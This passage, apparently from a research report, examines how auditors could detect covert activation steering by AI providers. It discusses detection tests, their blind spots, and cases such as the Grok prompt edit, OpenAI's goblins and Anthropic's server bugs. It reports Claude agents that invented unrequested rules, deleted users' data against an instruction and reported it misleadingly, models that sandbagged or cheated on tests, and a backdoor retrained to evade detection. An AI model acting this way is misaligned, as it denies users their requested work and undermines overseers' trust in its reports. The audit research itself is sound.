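AMS can also compare a model's separating direction with that of a clean reference model. The model passes if the cosine similarity is above 0.8 and the separation has changed by less than 20%. Messenger reports that this comparison catches the altered Gemma model, whose similarity fell to 0.70 in some layers. But at the layer where the clean model's separation is greatest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the altered model would have passed both checks there. The altered Llama model passed with or without a reference.

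Messenger explicitly excludes attacks that don't change the weights. For constant additive steering, a simple calculation shows why AMS would fail at the steered layer. The steering adds the same vector to both groups:

(μ⁺ + αv) − (μ⁻ + αv) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The groups' averages move together, so the separation between them keeps the same size and direction. Clamping a feature that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones would reduce the separation, and steering might change it in higher layers, but Messenger didn't test either case.

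### What the recording may leave out

All these methods depend on which activations the provider records and when. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a plug-in for vLLM, a program for serving language models. One component steers chosen layers during generation, and another saves activations for each prompt. An operator can change the steering vector, strength and layers for each request. In a system like this, a provider that records activations only for the prompt could miss steering that applies only to generated tokens.

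If the software saves a layer's activations just before steering them, that layer will look normal and the first difference will appear in the next one, so the auditor will detect the steering but place it one layer too high. If the steered layer is the last one, none of the saved activations will differ, and only the token probabilities or the text can show the change.

A provider may also use the plug-in to supply averages or lengths instead of full activations. An auditor with a reference model could still recover a constant steering vector by subtracting averages over tokens, but could not tell from them whether the difference varied from token to token, as it does under clamping. A list of lengths contains no information about direction.

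As with log-probabilities, the provider could run an unsteered copy on the served text and report that copy's activations, which would pass every test described above. The auditor could convert the last layer's activations into token probabilities and check whether the served answer is likely under them. An answer full of irrelevant mentions of bridges would probably fail this check, but a weakly steered answer might also be plausible for the unsteered model. To rule out the substitution, the auditor needs separate proof that the recorded activations come from the run that produced the answer.

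## How can steering be told apart from other causes?

An auditor who has shown that a served model differs from its reference still has to find out why. The model's answers alone can't reveal the cause, because a provider can produce identical behaviour in several ways. The auditor therefore changes one part of the system at a time and checks whether the difference remains. This can rule out some causes, but rarely all except steering. In three well-documented cases, developers traced odd behaviour to an edited prompt, server faults and a training reward, respectively, and some of that behaviour would have looked much like steering to an outsider.

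### Why outputs don't identify the cause

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls this the Inference Attribution Problem and gives a short proof. Suppose that, after some text, a model gives each possible next token w a probability P(w), and the provider wants the service to use different probabilities, Q(w). The provider can add this number to each token's logit:

log Q(w) − log P(w)

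Adding a number to a token's logit multiplies that token's probability by e raised to that number, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Here the multiplier is Q(w)/P(w), so the new probability is P(w) · Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w). These values already add up to 1, so the rescaling changes nothing.

For example, suppose the next word in a recipe is "butter" with a probability of 90%, "Paris" with 9% and "Eiffel" with 1%, and the provider wants 60%, 20% and 20%. Adding −0.41, 0.80 and 3.00 to the three logits achieves this. Another provider could train a model whose ordinary probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20% and serve it unadjusted. If the two services give the same probabilities after every text, no number of queries will tell them apart.

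The only condition on Q is that any token with zero probability under P must also have zero probability under Q. The proof covers a single position, but a provider can calculate a new adjustment at every position, so the result extends to whole answers. Camargo proves the result only for adjustments to logits, and argues more loosely that hidden prompts, retrieval and activation steering can overlap in the same way. A single steering vector is much less flexible than an arbitrary adjustment to every logit and couldn't produce every possible Q.

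The proof also assumes that some model has Q as its ordinary probabilities. A model with a particular last layer may be unable to produce those probabilities, so the geometric checks on log-probabilities can expose a bias on a few tokens. Camargo accepts that log-probabilities, published weights, timing measurements or server inspections can reduce the problem. The paper is conceptual and presents no evidence that any major provider secretly adjusts its outputs.

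The result limits what an auditor can prove from the model's answers. When two explanations fit those answers equally well, the auditor can still reasonably favor one if only that one also explains why the problem began when it did.

### When steering and a change of weights are the same thing

For the simplest kind of steering, even full access to the activations may not separate the two. The correction that a transformer layer adds to the residual stream typically ends with a multiplication by a matrix W and, in many models, the addition of a constant vector b, the bias. If a is the vector that W multiplies, and the provider adds αv to the stream after this layer at every token, the result is

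h + (Wa + b) + αv = h + Wa + (b + αv)

A model steered by adding αv, with its original weights, produces the same later activations, logits and probabilities as an unsteered model with a bias of b + αv in place of b, apart from rounding. Turner and colleagues' comparison of steering to "virtual bias terms" is therefore exact in this case. Some models, including Llama, have no such bias, but a provider could easily add one.

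If a service behaves like this, steering the model and editing its weights differ only in where the provider keeps αv. The location matters because a provider can switch on a vector in the serving software for one customer or for one hour. An inspector who compared the weight files with an earlier copy would also miss that vector, though they would find an edited bias.

Steering is equivalent to a constant bias only if it adds the same vector at every token. A constant bias can't reproduce steering that begins only when the answer starts or that depends on the request. Clamping adds (c − f(x))d, which is a constant, cd, minus the output of one neuron that takes h as input and outputs along d. A provider could add that neuron to the model as a tiny extra layer, but ordinary fine-tuning only adjusts existing parameters and would at best approximate it.

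Fine-tuning usually changes many weights in many layers, so an auditor who can recompute the activations from the original weights would seldom mistake it for a single added steering vector.

### What each cause looks like from outside

Most outsiders have to rely on cruder comparisons. They can send requests through the API, the interface for programmers, which often leaves out the product's hidden prompt. They can also open a new account or, if the weights are public, run the model elsewhere. The table shows how each change should affect an odd behaviour.

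| Cause | Signs in the answers | API without the product's prompt | Fresh account | Same weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product's hidden prompt | A recurring topic in fluent text | Disappears | Stays | Disappears |
| Memory of earlier chats | Details from the user's own history | Usually disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Retrieved text | Facts or wording from particular documents | Usually disappears | Usually stays | Disappears |
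| Fine-tuning | A habit that appears with many different prompts | Stays | Stays | Stays, if the published weights include the fine-tuning |
| Routing | Abrupt changes in ability, style or speed | May stay | May stay | Disappears |
| Sampling or hardware fault | Errors with no common subject, on some requests | May stay | May stay | Disappears |
| Steering in the product only | Related words, a recurring topic or, at high strength, broken text | Disappears | Stays | Disappears |
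| Steering in the product and the API | The same | Stays | Stays | Disappears |

A hidden prompt and steering applied only in the product give the same results in all three tests. If the behaviour disappears in the API, the auditor can largely rule out the weights that the product and the API share as the cause, but not steering. If the behaviour stays, the product's prompt can't be the only cause, though the API may have its own hidden prompt. Mei and colleagues tested one endpoint that openly added a prompt.

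Running the test in reverse is more informative when the auditor knows the product's prompt. The auditor sends that prompt through the API, and if the behaviour appears, the prompt is enough to cause it. If not, something else is probably involved, or the auditor's copy of the prompt is incomplete.

Auditors can try to get the prompt by asking the model to repeat its instructions. If the model doesn't reveal any, a prompt could still be the cause, since providers often tell models to keep their instructions private. Models also make up instructions, and one steered towards bridges might well make up a prompt about bridges. Asking in several ways, in separate conversations and with random sampling, can help expose an invented prompt, because it would probably change between attempts, while a real one should come back in nearly the same words.

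Testing from a fresh account with web search turned off rules out the user's stored history and most retrieved text as causes, but not personalisation by country or device. The provider may also put the new account in a different experimental group from the user's, so the auditor should use several accounts.

To check for routing, the auditor can send the same request many times in separate conversations and see whether the answers fall into two distinct groups. Some providers disclose their routing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if it is about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology. A tester who didn't know this could mistake a weaker model's answers for those of a sabotaged Fable. Steering that is on for some requests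 and off for others could also produce two groups of answers, so finding them doesn't prove routing.

The date the behaviour began can also help identify its cause. A habit that first appears with a new model version suggests training, though providers often rewrite prompts at the same time. One that appears and disappears within hours is unlikely to come from new training, although a provider can quickly swap in different weights. Timing does little to distinguish prompts from steering, because a provider can change either at any time.

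Running the same weights elsewhere gives the clearest result. If an independent copy shows the same fixation under an ordinary prompt, the weights are enough to explain it. If it doesn't, either the way the provider serves the model is causing the fixation, or the provider is serving different weights. For closed models, the nearest substitute is to test the same model through a cloud company, but the developer supplies that version too and could have steered it the same way.

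None of these tests gives a result that only steering could produce. After an auditor has ruled out memory, retrieval, routing and the product's prompt, the cause could still be steering, unpublished fine-tuning or a prompt that the provider adds to every request.

### Two fixations that did not come from steering

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling people about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a Baltimore Orioles player. Grok answered the question, then gave a monologue about the farmers. It kept bringing up the attacks in its replies for a few hours.

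The replies were much like Golden Gate Claude's. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made at about 3:15 that morning to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Users also received replies from Grok stating that its instructions required it to accept the story as real. These replies fit xAI's account, but a model steered towards the subject might have produced the same claim without any such instruction.

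Comparing the bot with Grok's API during those hours would have helped, because xAI said the change affected only the bot's prompt. Normal answers from the API would have made a change to shared weights unlikely, but they would not have ruled out steering limited to the bot. The evidence that the prompt was the cause is mostly xAI's own statement. That statement is believable, because editing a prompt takes far less skill than steering a model and xAI had little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing explanation.

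xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for biased statements in February, as The Decoder (2025) notes. After the May incident, IT-Online reports, the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now send a published prompt through the API and compare the answers with the bot's. They can't confirm that the bot receives the same text.

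The goblins in OpenAI's models had a different origin, and the company published evidence for it that no outsider could have collected. OpenAI examined outputs from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for good answers, and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

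This explained the goblins in the Nerdy personality but not those elsewhere, so OpenAI tracked how often they appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit then grew stronger because outputs that contained it became training examples. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. The model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

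OpenAI then added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, telling GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins, and published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. The instruction hid a fixation that came from the weights, so an auditor who tested only the product might have missed it. The case also shows that a simple instruction can suppress a trained habit, so a fixation that stops when a user asks the model to stop did not necessarily come from a prompt.

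An outsider could have worked out part of this explanation. The rise after new model releases suggested that training was involved, and the concentration in one personality suggested that its prompt was too. Both did contribute. But OpenAI could have produced similar counts by amplifying a feature for mythical creatures a little more with each release. Only the company's training records make the reward a much better explanation than steering.

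### Server faults that users took for a policy

In August 2025, many users complained that Claude was getting worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly changed it. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the problems to three overlapping bugs and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

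| Fault | Introduced | Effect on answers | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | 5 August | Lower quality | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A misconfiguration made unsuitable tokens likely | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own API |
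| A compiler bug could drop the most probable token | 25–26 August | Poorer choice of words | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, on Anthropic's own API |

Outsiders' best test would have been to compare hosts. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs didn't affect third-party platforms. A tester who sent the same requests to Anthropic and Google at the end of August could have found that one service was worse and concluded that the shared weights probably weren't the cause. But steering on Anthropic's servers alone would have given the same result.

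The content of the errors was clearer evidence of a fault. A stray Thai greeting in one answer and broken code in another have no subject in common, whereas an amplified concept should favour related words. The compiler bug affected token selection, after the model had calculated its probabilities. An auditor with access to the activations and logits would have found them normal and could have ruled out steering as the cause of that bug's errors. The misrouted requests were harder to diagnose from text, because a generally worse answer has no particular subject that would reveal the cause.

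The problem also affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, while others noticed nothing. A user with a long run of bad answers could easily have suspected that Anthropic was targeting them. They could reasonably have checked this by starting new conversations and comparing results with other users.

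The date of onset was of limited help. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, but even its own engineers didn't connect the two at once. Outsiders had only the public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), which first listed Opus 3 as affected on 12 September, more than two weeks after the deployment.

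Anthropic had trouble diagnosing the decline even with full access. Its evaluations didn't detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. Even an honest provider may therefore not know for certain what caused a particular bad answer.

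### Did Claude sabotage machine-learning work?

In late November 2026, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially in machine learning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses. Many people found the accusation believable because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June with hidden safeguards against some AI research. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) described those safeguards as if they were still in force, more than five months after Anthropic had replaced them.

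The most detailed account of the users' evidence is an article from the blog ZeroHedge, reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026). It describes a comparison by Astropulse, a pixel artist who develops image models. A model Claude helped him build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, built something different from what it described and given the model too few high-resolution examples.

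The other prominent case came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. Hours after making his accusation, he published a timeline based on Claude's work logs, along with some redacted records. By his account, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference members had stated about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, its helper agents had labelled ethnicity and skin tone as protected and set them aside. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay, but another agent deleted them within hours. Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had stated preferences about looks lost all of those preferences.

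One of the people Kozloski invited to check the logs, who posts as Crémieux, disputed that Claude had done this silently. Claude had told the engineer that the fix dropped those preferences, and the summary for reviewers mentioned it in one line. Kozloski replied that only a bot had read all the code, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

Anthropic's Edwin Arbus answered that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed much of the behaviour to overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. As a stopgap, the company advised users to have Claude review its self-imposed rules and drop any it no longer needed.

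Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Anthropic acknowledged a separate restriction. The company used training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development, and its documentation reportedly says ordinary programming is unaffected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a statement that the version given to the outside evaluator METR "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Arbus distinguished the restriction from sabotage because it lowers the model's ability without secretly damaging a user's work. A user who gets a poor training script may find it hard to tell whether the restriction or sabotage caused it.

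Keeper's logs are the strongest evidence on the users' side. If they are accurate, Claude broke an instruction and gave misleading reports about it, and the company's customers were worse off. The logs don't establish that Anthropic intended this. They show one agent passing a rule to the next through written notes, which fits the overcaution explanation and requires no intervention at runtime. There is also no obvious reason why a safeguard against frontier AI research would affect a matchmaking service. But we can't tell from the logs why the first agent invented the rule. Training that makes Claude careful about ethnicity is a likely reason, though steering towards caution is also possible.

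The audits by other models are much weaker evidence. Kozloski asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. Another developer, who posts as Wappy, asked Neon to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" in work by Claude Opus, and Neon labelled 142 of 413 changes "security theater". Both prompts named Claude and the wrongdoing to look for, and a model that tries to be helpful may present ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Claude's own confessions have the same flaw. In El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, points out that a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise whether or not its choices were good.

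The published accounts also lack controls. Nobody describes running the same audit prompt on code written by people or by Gemini. A game developer, Youssof Al Toukhi, unintentionally came closest. He blamed Claude for 58 harmful policies in his game, but his own audit attributed only about 40 to AI agents and the rest to colleagues or unfinished defaults. Arbus said that Astropulse's comparison was not side by side, because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon may have benefited from work that Claude had already done. Even without that problem, one training run with each model is weak evidence of how they usually compare.

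No independent evidence supports Anthropic's explanation either. Arbus asked affected users for their session identifiers, but users who distrust the company have little reason to accept its interpretation of the records. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent critic, asked for third-party tests instead.

A controlled experiment could do much to tell these explanations apart, because they imply different results. Overcaution should harm long tasks on any subject and lessen when users tell Claude to drop its self-made rules. A hidden safeguard against AI research should also harm short research tasks, and telling Claude to drop its rules should make little difference. The acknowledged training limits should affect Fable 5.2 but not Opus 5.5.

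The testers would give Claude and a rival model the same starting code and instructions for two kinds of task: machine-learning research and other programming of similar difficulty. Graders wouldn't know which model did the work. Suppose Claude succeeded at 80% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the research tasks, while the rival scored 78% and 74%. Claude's drop would be 16 points larger than the rival's. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 230 independent tasks of each kind for each model, and fewer if both models attempted the same tasks. The testers should repeat this with Opus 5.5, since a gap in Fable 5.2 alone would fit the restriction that Anthropic has already admitted.

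The code audits need a similar design. An auditor could remove the authors' names, mix Claude's code with code by people and other models, and ask reviewers to list defects without mentioning sabotage to them. If Claude's code had no more unexplained restrictions than the rest, the accusation would lose most of its support. If it had many more, and mainly in machine-learning projects, overcaution would be a poor explanation. Even then, determining whether the cause was training, a hidden prompt or steering would require Anthropic's records of what ran in those sessions.

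## What if the steering is weak or applied only to some requests?

Steering that acts only on certain requests doesn't affect the others, so an auditor who never sends a request that triggers it can't detect it, even with access to the activations. Weak steering can change every answer, but an auditor who reads only text may need many thousands of answers to notice. Both kinds of steering reduce a test's power to detect a real difference, though better prompts can restore much of that power.

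### Steering with a switch

Researchers developed conditional steering to fix a problem with refusals. If an engineer adds a refusal vector on every request, the model refuses dangerous requests but may also refuse to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a second vector that works as a switch:

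h' = h + g · αv

Here v is the refusal vector, and g is 1 if the request meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. To set g, the software measures how closely h lines up with a condition vector and compares the result with a threshold. The condition vector comes from contrasting activations on 4,050 harmful requests with activations on harmless ones. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the software made this check at layer 7 and switched refusal on when the similarity was below 0.048. Once on, the steering continued for the rest of the answer.

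Engineers can combine several conditions so that a model refuses only hate speech and legal questions. They can also reverse the comparison so that the model answers only questions about health.

Lee and colleagues tested the switch on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that they had not used to build it. The table gives refusal rates for three models with and without conditional steering. It also shows how many answers an auditor would need from each version to detect the change, calculated with the earlier formula at 80% power and a 5% false positive rate.

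| Model | Harmful requests refused | Answers needed | Harmless requests refused | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | about 16 | 0% → 2.2% | about 350 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | about 30 | 5.2% → 6.0% | about 13,000 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | about 10 | 1.0% → 2.4% | about 1,300 |

The smallest figures are rough because the formula assumes larger samples. An auditor who correctly guesses which requests trigger the steering needs a few dozen answers at most. An auditor who sends only harmless requests has to rely on the steering turning on by mistake. In OLMo, refusals of harmless requests rose by only four in 500, which could be chance.

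Later methods replace the on–off switch with gradual control. According to the survey of earlier work in *GAPS* (2026), *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength using the output of a trained classifier, while *GAPS* sets it for each neuron at each step of the answer. *AlphaSteer* (2025) constrains refusal steering so that it should be close to zero on harmless requests. A switch that is off leaves no trace, but a gradual method may leave a tiny difference on every request, which an auditor with access to log-probabilities or activations might detect.

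Behaviour that appears only on certain topics isn't evidence of steering in particular, because weight edits can also cause it. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) produces selective refusal by editing a model's weights and uses the method of Lee and colleagues as a baseline.

The tests that best detect constant steering lose the most sensitivity when only some requests are steered. In the log-probability test described earlier, the auditor sends only the letter "x", which is unlikely to trigger steering applied only to requests about weapons or training infrastructure. If it doesn't trigger the steering, the log-probabilities will be normal however often the auditor repeats the request. The test becomes very sensitive again if the auditor sends one request that does trigger it.

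### When few requests are affected

Suppose an auditor has no idea what the condition is and sends requests that resemble ordinary traffic. If a share q of traffic meets the condition, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of including at least one that does is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

Anthropic estimated that the original Fable 5 safeguard affected 0.03% of requests, which makes n about 10,000. A sample of that size would contain three affected requests on average, and the auditor would still have to recognise them. If the auditor recognised only one affected answer in five, they would need about 50,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching one.

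If an intervention only makes answers worse, an auditor may be unable to tell whether any single answer was affected, and then has to compare the served model's success rate with that of a model without the intervention. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks normally and 60% when the intervention acts. If it acts on 0.03% of requests, the success rate over all traffic falls from 80% to 79.994%, and detecting that drop would take about 700 million answers from each model. If every task triggers the intervention, about 80 answers from each are enough.

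If an auditor who would recognise any affected answer finds none in 10,000 representative requests, they can be 95% confident that steering affects less than about 0.03% of such traffic. But a particular customer's requests may be quite unlike that traffic. Anthropic said the affected requests were concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have acted on roughly 30% or more of their requests. Companies that build models probably send far more traffic than average, which would lower that share.

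A provider could in principle also steer only certain accounts, although Anthropic described the Fable 5 condition by the subject of the request. Sending more requests from an unaffected account wouldn't help an auditor, because the chance of a positive result would stay at the test's false positive rate. If steering applied to 0.1% of accounts, the auditor would need about 3,000 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected account. It would be much easier to get help from customers who are likely to be affected.

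### When the effect is small

When steering is weak, every request provides some evidence, but very little. The table shows how many answers an auditor needs from each model when the reference model mentions a concept in 0.5% of its answers.

| Served model's intrusion rate | Difference | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5 points | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 4,700 |
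| 0.75% | 0.25 points | about 15,600 |
| 0.6% | 0.1 points | about 86,000 |
| 0.55% | 0.05 points | about 330,000 |

The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so halving a small difference nearly quadruples the work.

Larger samples reduce random error but not bias, so spending more money doesn't solve this on its own. A judge with a specificity of 99% wrongly reports a mention in 1% of the answers without one, which is twice the reference model's true rate. If the served model's style made the judge 0.05 percentage points more likely to make that mistake, the error would look like the effect in the last row. Small differences between honest hosts cause the same problem.

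Log-probabilities make weak steering much easier to detect. If steering raises the probability of a particular word by 10%, its log-probability rises by about 0.095. With the noise of 0.3 assumed earlier, detecting that rise would take about 155 queries to each model. An intrusion rate isn't the probability of one word, so this figure is only loosely comparable with the 330,000 answers, but an auditor with both kinds of access should still start with log-probabilities.

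An auditor who has only text can detect weak steering with fewer answers by choosing prompts on which the concept comes up fairly often. Suppose steering doubles the odds of a mention on every prompt. If the reference model mentions bridges in 0.5% of its answers, detecting this takes about 4,700 answers from each model. At 5% it takes about 510, and at 50% about 140. A question about what to see in California may therefore test for weak steering better than one about bread. This reverses the earlier advice to avoid such prompts, and it works only with a good reference model, because an unsteered model would often mention the bridge too.

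### Matched pairs

To detect conditional steering, an auditor can test the subjects a provider has a reason to restrict. Published policies and terms of service are good places to find them, and the original Fable 5 card named three examples. Without such a list, the auditor can still test many guesses. Testing 200 subjects for a fall in success from 80% to 60%, with the Bonferroni correction, would take about 210 tasks per subject on each model, or 42,000 tasks per model. That is a large audit, but it is a tiny fraction of 700 million.

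A matched pair consists of two requests that differ only in the suspected condition. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the developer Jonathon Ready described his worry that a hidden policy could spoil Claude's advice on the embedding and ranking models he had trained for a small travel app. To test for such a policy, an auditor could present the same faulty training script once as part of a travel app and once as part of a pipeline for pretraining a large language model. If a safeguard against frontier research is active, the second set of answers should be worse across many scripts. Ready still couldn't tell from this test whether the safeguard had affected any one conversation.

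Pairing also removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. Suppose the model succeeds at 80% of the travel versions and 60% of the pretraining versions. If it succeeds only at the travel version in 22% of pairs and only at the pretraining version in 2%, you need about 45 pairs to detect the difference, compared with about 80 unrelated tasks of each kind.

The weakness of the design is that an unsteered model may also respond differently to the two descriptions, because good advice for a huge training run isn't always good advice for a small one. The auditor therefore has to give the same pairs to a reference model or, if none is available, to models from other companies, and check whether the gap between responses is larger in the served model. This requires more pairs, because the auditor is now comparing two gaps, each with its own error.

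The auditor can use the same idea to test whether steering depends on the account. The auditor sends identical requests, over the same period and in random order, from accounts of AI laboratories and accounts of bakeries. The number of accounts matters more than the number of requests. With three accounts of each type, there are 20 ways to choose three of the six accounts, so even if all three laboratories got worse answers than all three bakeries, the probability of that happening by chance would be 5%. With five of each, it would be 0.4%.

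### Pooling evidence from users

Real users have accounts an auditor can't create and send requests an auditor wouldn't think of, so combining data from many users could reveal a condition for steering that nobody had guessed. Complaints on social media are a poor substitute for this data, as the accusations against Claude in November 2026 showed.

Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Pietro Schirano, a startup founder with an Anthropic contract, accused Claude of trying to sabotage AI research at every stage. Arbus, speaking for Anthropic, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research at runtime, though it did for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. This denial covers runtime interventions such as steering, whereas his better-known statement was about training. Schirano had already built a tool, DoNotSabotage, to keep his work from being sent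 to Claude. The precaution is sensible for someone who believes the accusation, but if many such users took it, the people most likely to be affected would stop producing evidence.

An ordinary fault could also account for many of the complaints. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. In open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions of medium difficulty. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software around the model reduced these early stops. Without any sabotage, a service with a million such programming sessions a day would leave tens of thousands unfinished, which could supply many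 convincing examples on social media.

Pooling sessions from many users can still detect changes of this size. Telling 4% from 13% takes about 150 sessions with each model, and telling 4% from 6% takes about 1,900. A single developer rarely has that many comparable sessions, but a few hundred volunteers easily could. They would need to send prompts the auditor assigned at random and record every result, including the good ones. Otherwise the auditor would mostly receive bad results from people who were already suspicious.

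### Finding an unknown condition from activations

Activation access makes an affected request much easier to recognise. An auditor with a copy of the unsteered weights can recompute each sampled request, and the three affected requests in 10,000 should stand out even if their answers look ordinary, provided the sample includes them.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that needs neither the exact trigger nor the exact original weights. It is meant for behaviour that training has stored in a model's weights, such as a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only after a particular trigger. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so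 the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The auditor then scores new prompts by how far apart the two models are:

score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The sum runs over the layers and uses the last token of the prompt. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy did not learn.

The score also tends to be high for prompts that merely resemble the trigger, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know what the trigger is. The researchers trained one model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, then scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. About 26 of the 518 groups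 will be in the top 5% for any model, so an auditor who wanted a test and not just a ranking would need a threshold of about 3.7 standard deviations, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Of these two groups, only the Harry Potter prompts would exceed it.

Across eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the real trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal. For a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the method ranked the one relevant group of prompts first. For a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, the group of prompts in that format scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal. Results were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, where prompts on sensitive topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal for Qwen but only 0.9 for DeepSeek.

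Haselhorst and colleagues also retrained the Harry Potter model to evade the method. This cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to at most 48%, so hiding the behaviour also made it much less reliable. They tried this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers also deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to triggers, so the results look somewhat better than they would in a fully blind search.

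None of these models was steered. An auditor who applied the method to a downloaded weight file could not detect steering that happens only in the provider's serving software. The method might detect conditional steering in activations recorded from the live service, because the copy would learn the unsteered behaviour and diverge when the steering turned on. Steering that starts only with the answer would not show at the last token of the prompt. Constant steering would also go undetected, because the copy would learn it too. The researchers exclude behaviour without a narrow trigger for the same reason.

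When the condition triggers refusals, there is a simpler way to search for it. Haselhorst and colleagues cite work by Rager and others that maps a model's forbidden topics by writing the beginning of its answer and letting it continue. This can find topics the model refuses to discuss, but it may miss a safeguard that quietly weakens answers without causing refusals.

### Can an undetectable effect matter across millions of conversations?

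Suppose steering raises mentions of a product from 0.5% to 0.55% of answers. Someone who reads 2,000 answers a year will see about one extra mention, but a service that gives ten million answers a day will produce 5,000 of them daily. Because these mentions all favour the same product, they would not cancel out across users, as random errors in different directions partly would.

Some of the cases described earlier suggest that such changes can matter. Amplifying a feature for opposition to abortion also shifted Claude's answers on immigration, and a user who read one of those answers would have had no reason to suspect anything. Rare effects can also do serious harm if they influence expensive decisions. One piece of weakened advice about a large training run could do far more harm to a laboratory than an irrelevant remark about a bridge would do to thousands of readers.

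Under these assumptions the extra mentions are certain, but they may not change what people believe or do. The steering experiments measured what models wrote, not how readers reacted. People ignore much of what a chatbot tells them, and a single extra mention a year may not affect anyone. Ordinary updates also cause larger shifts than the one in this example, such as the goblins in ChatGPT, apparently without affecting users' decisions. Any influence probably depends heavily on the subject. A slight tilt in recommendations towards a medicine or a candidate is more worrying than one towards a landmark.

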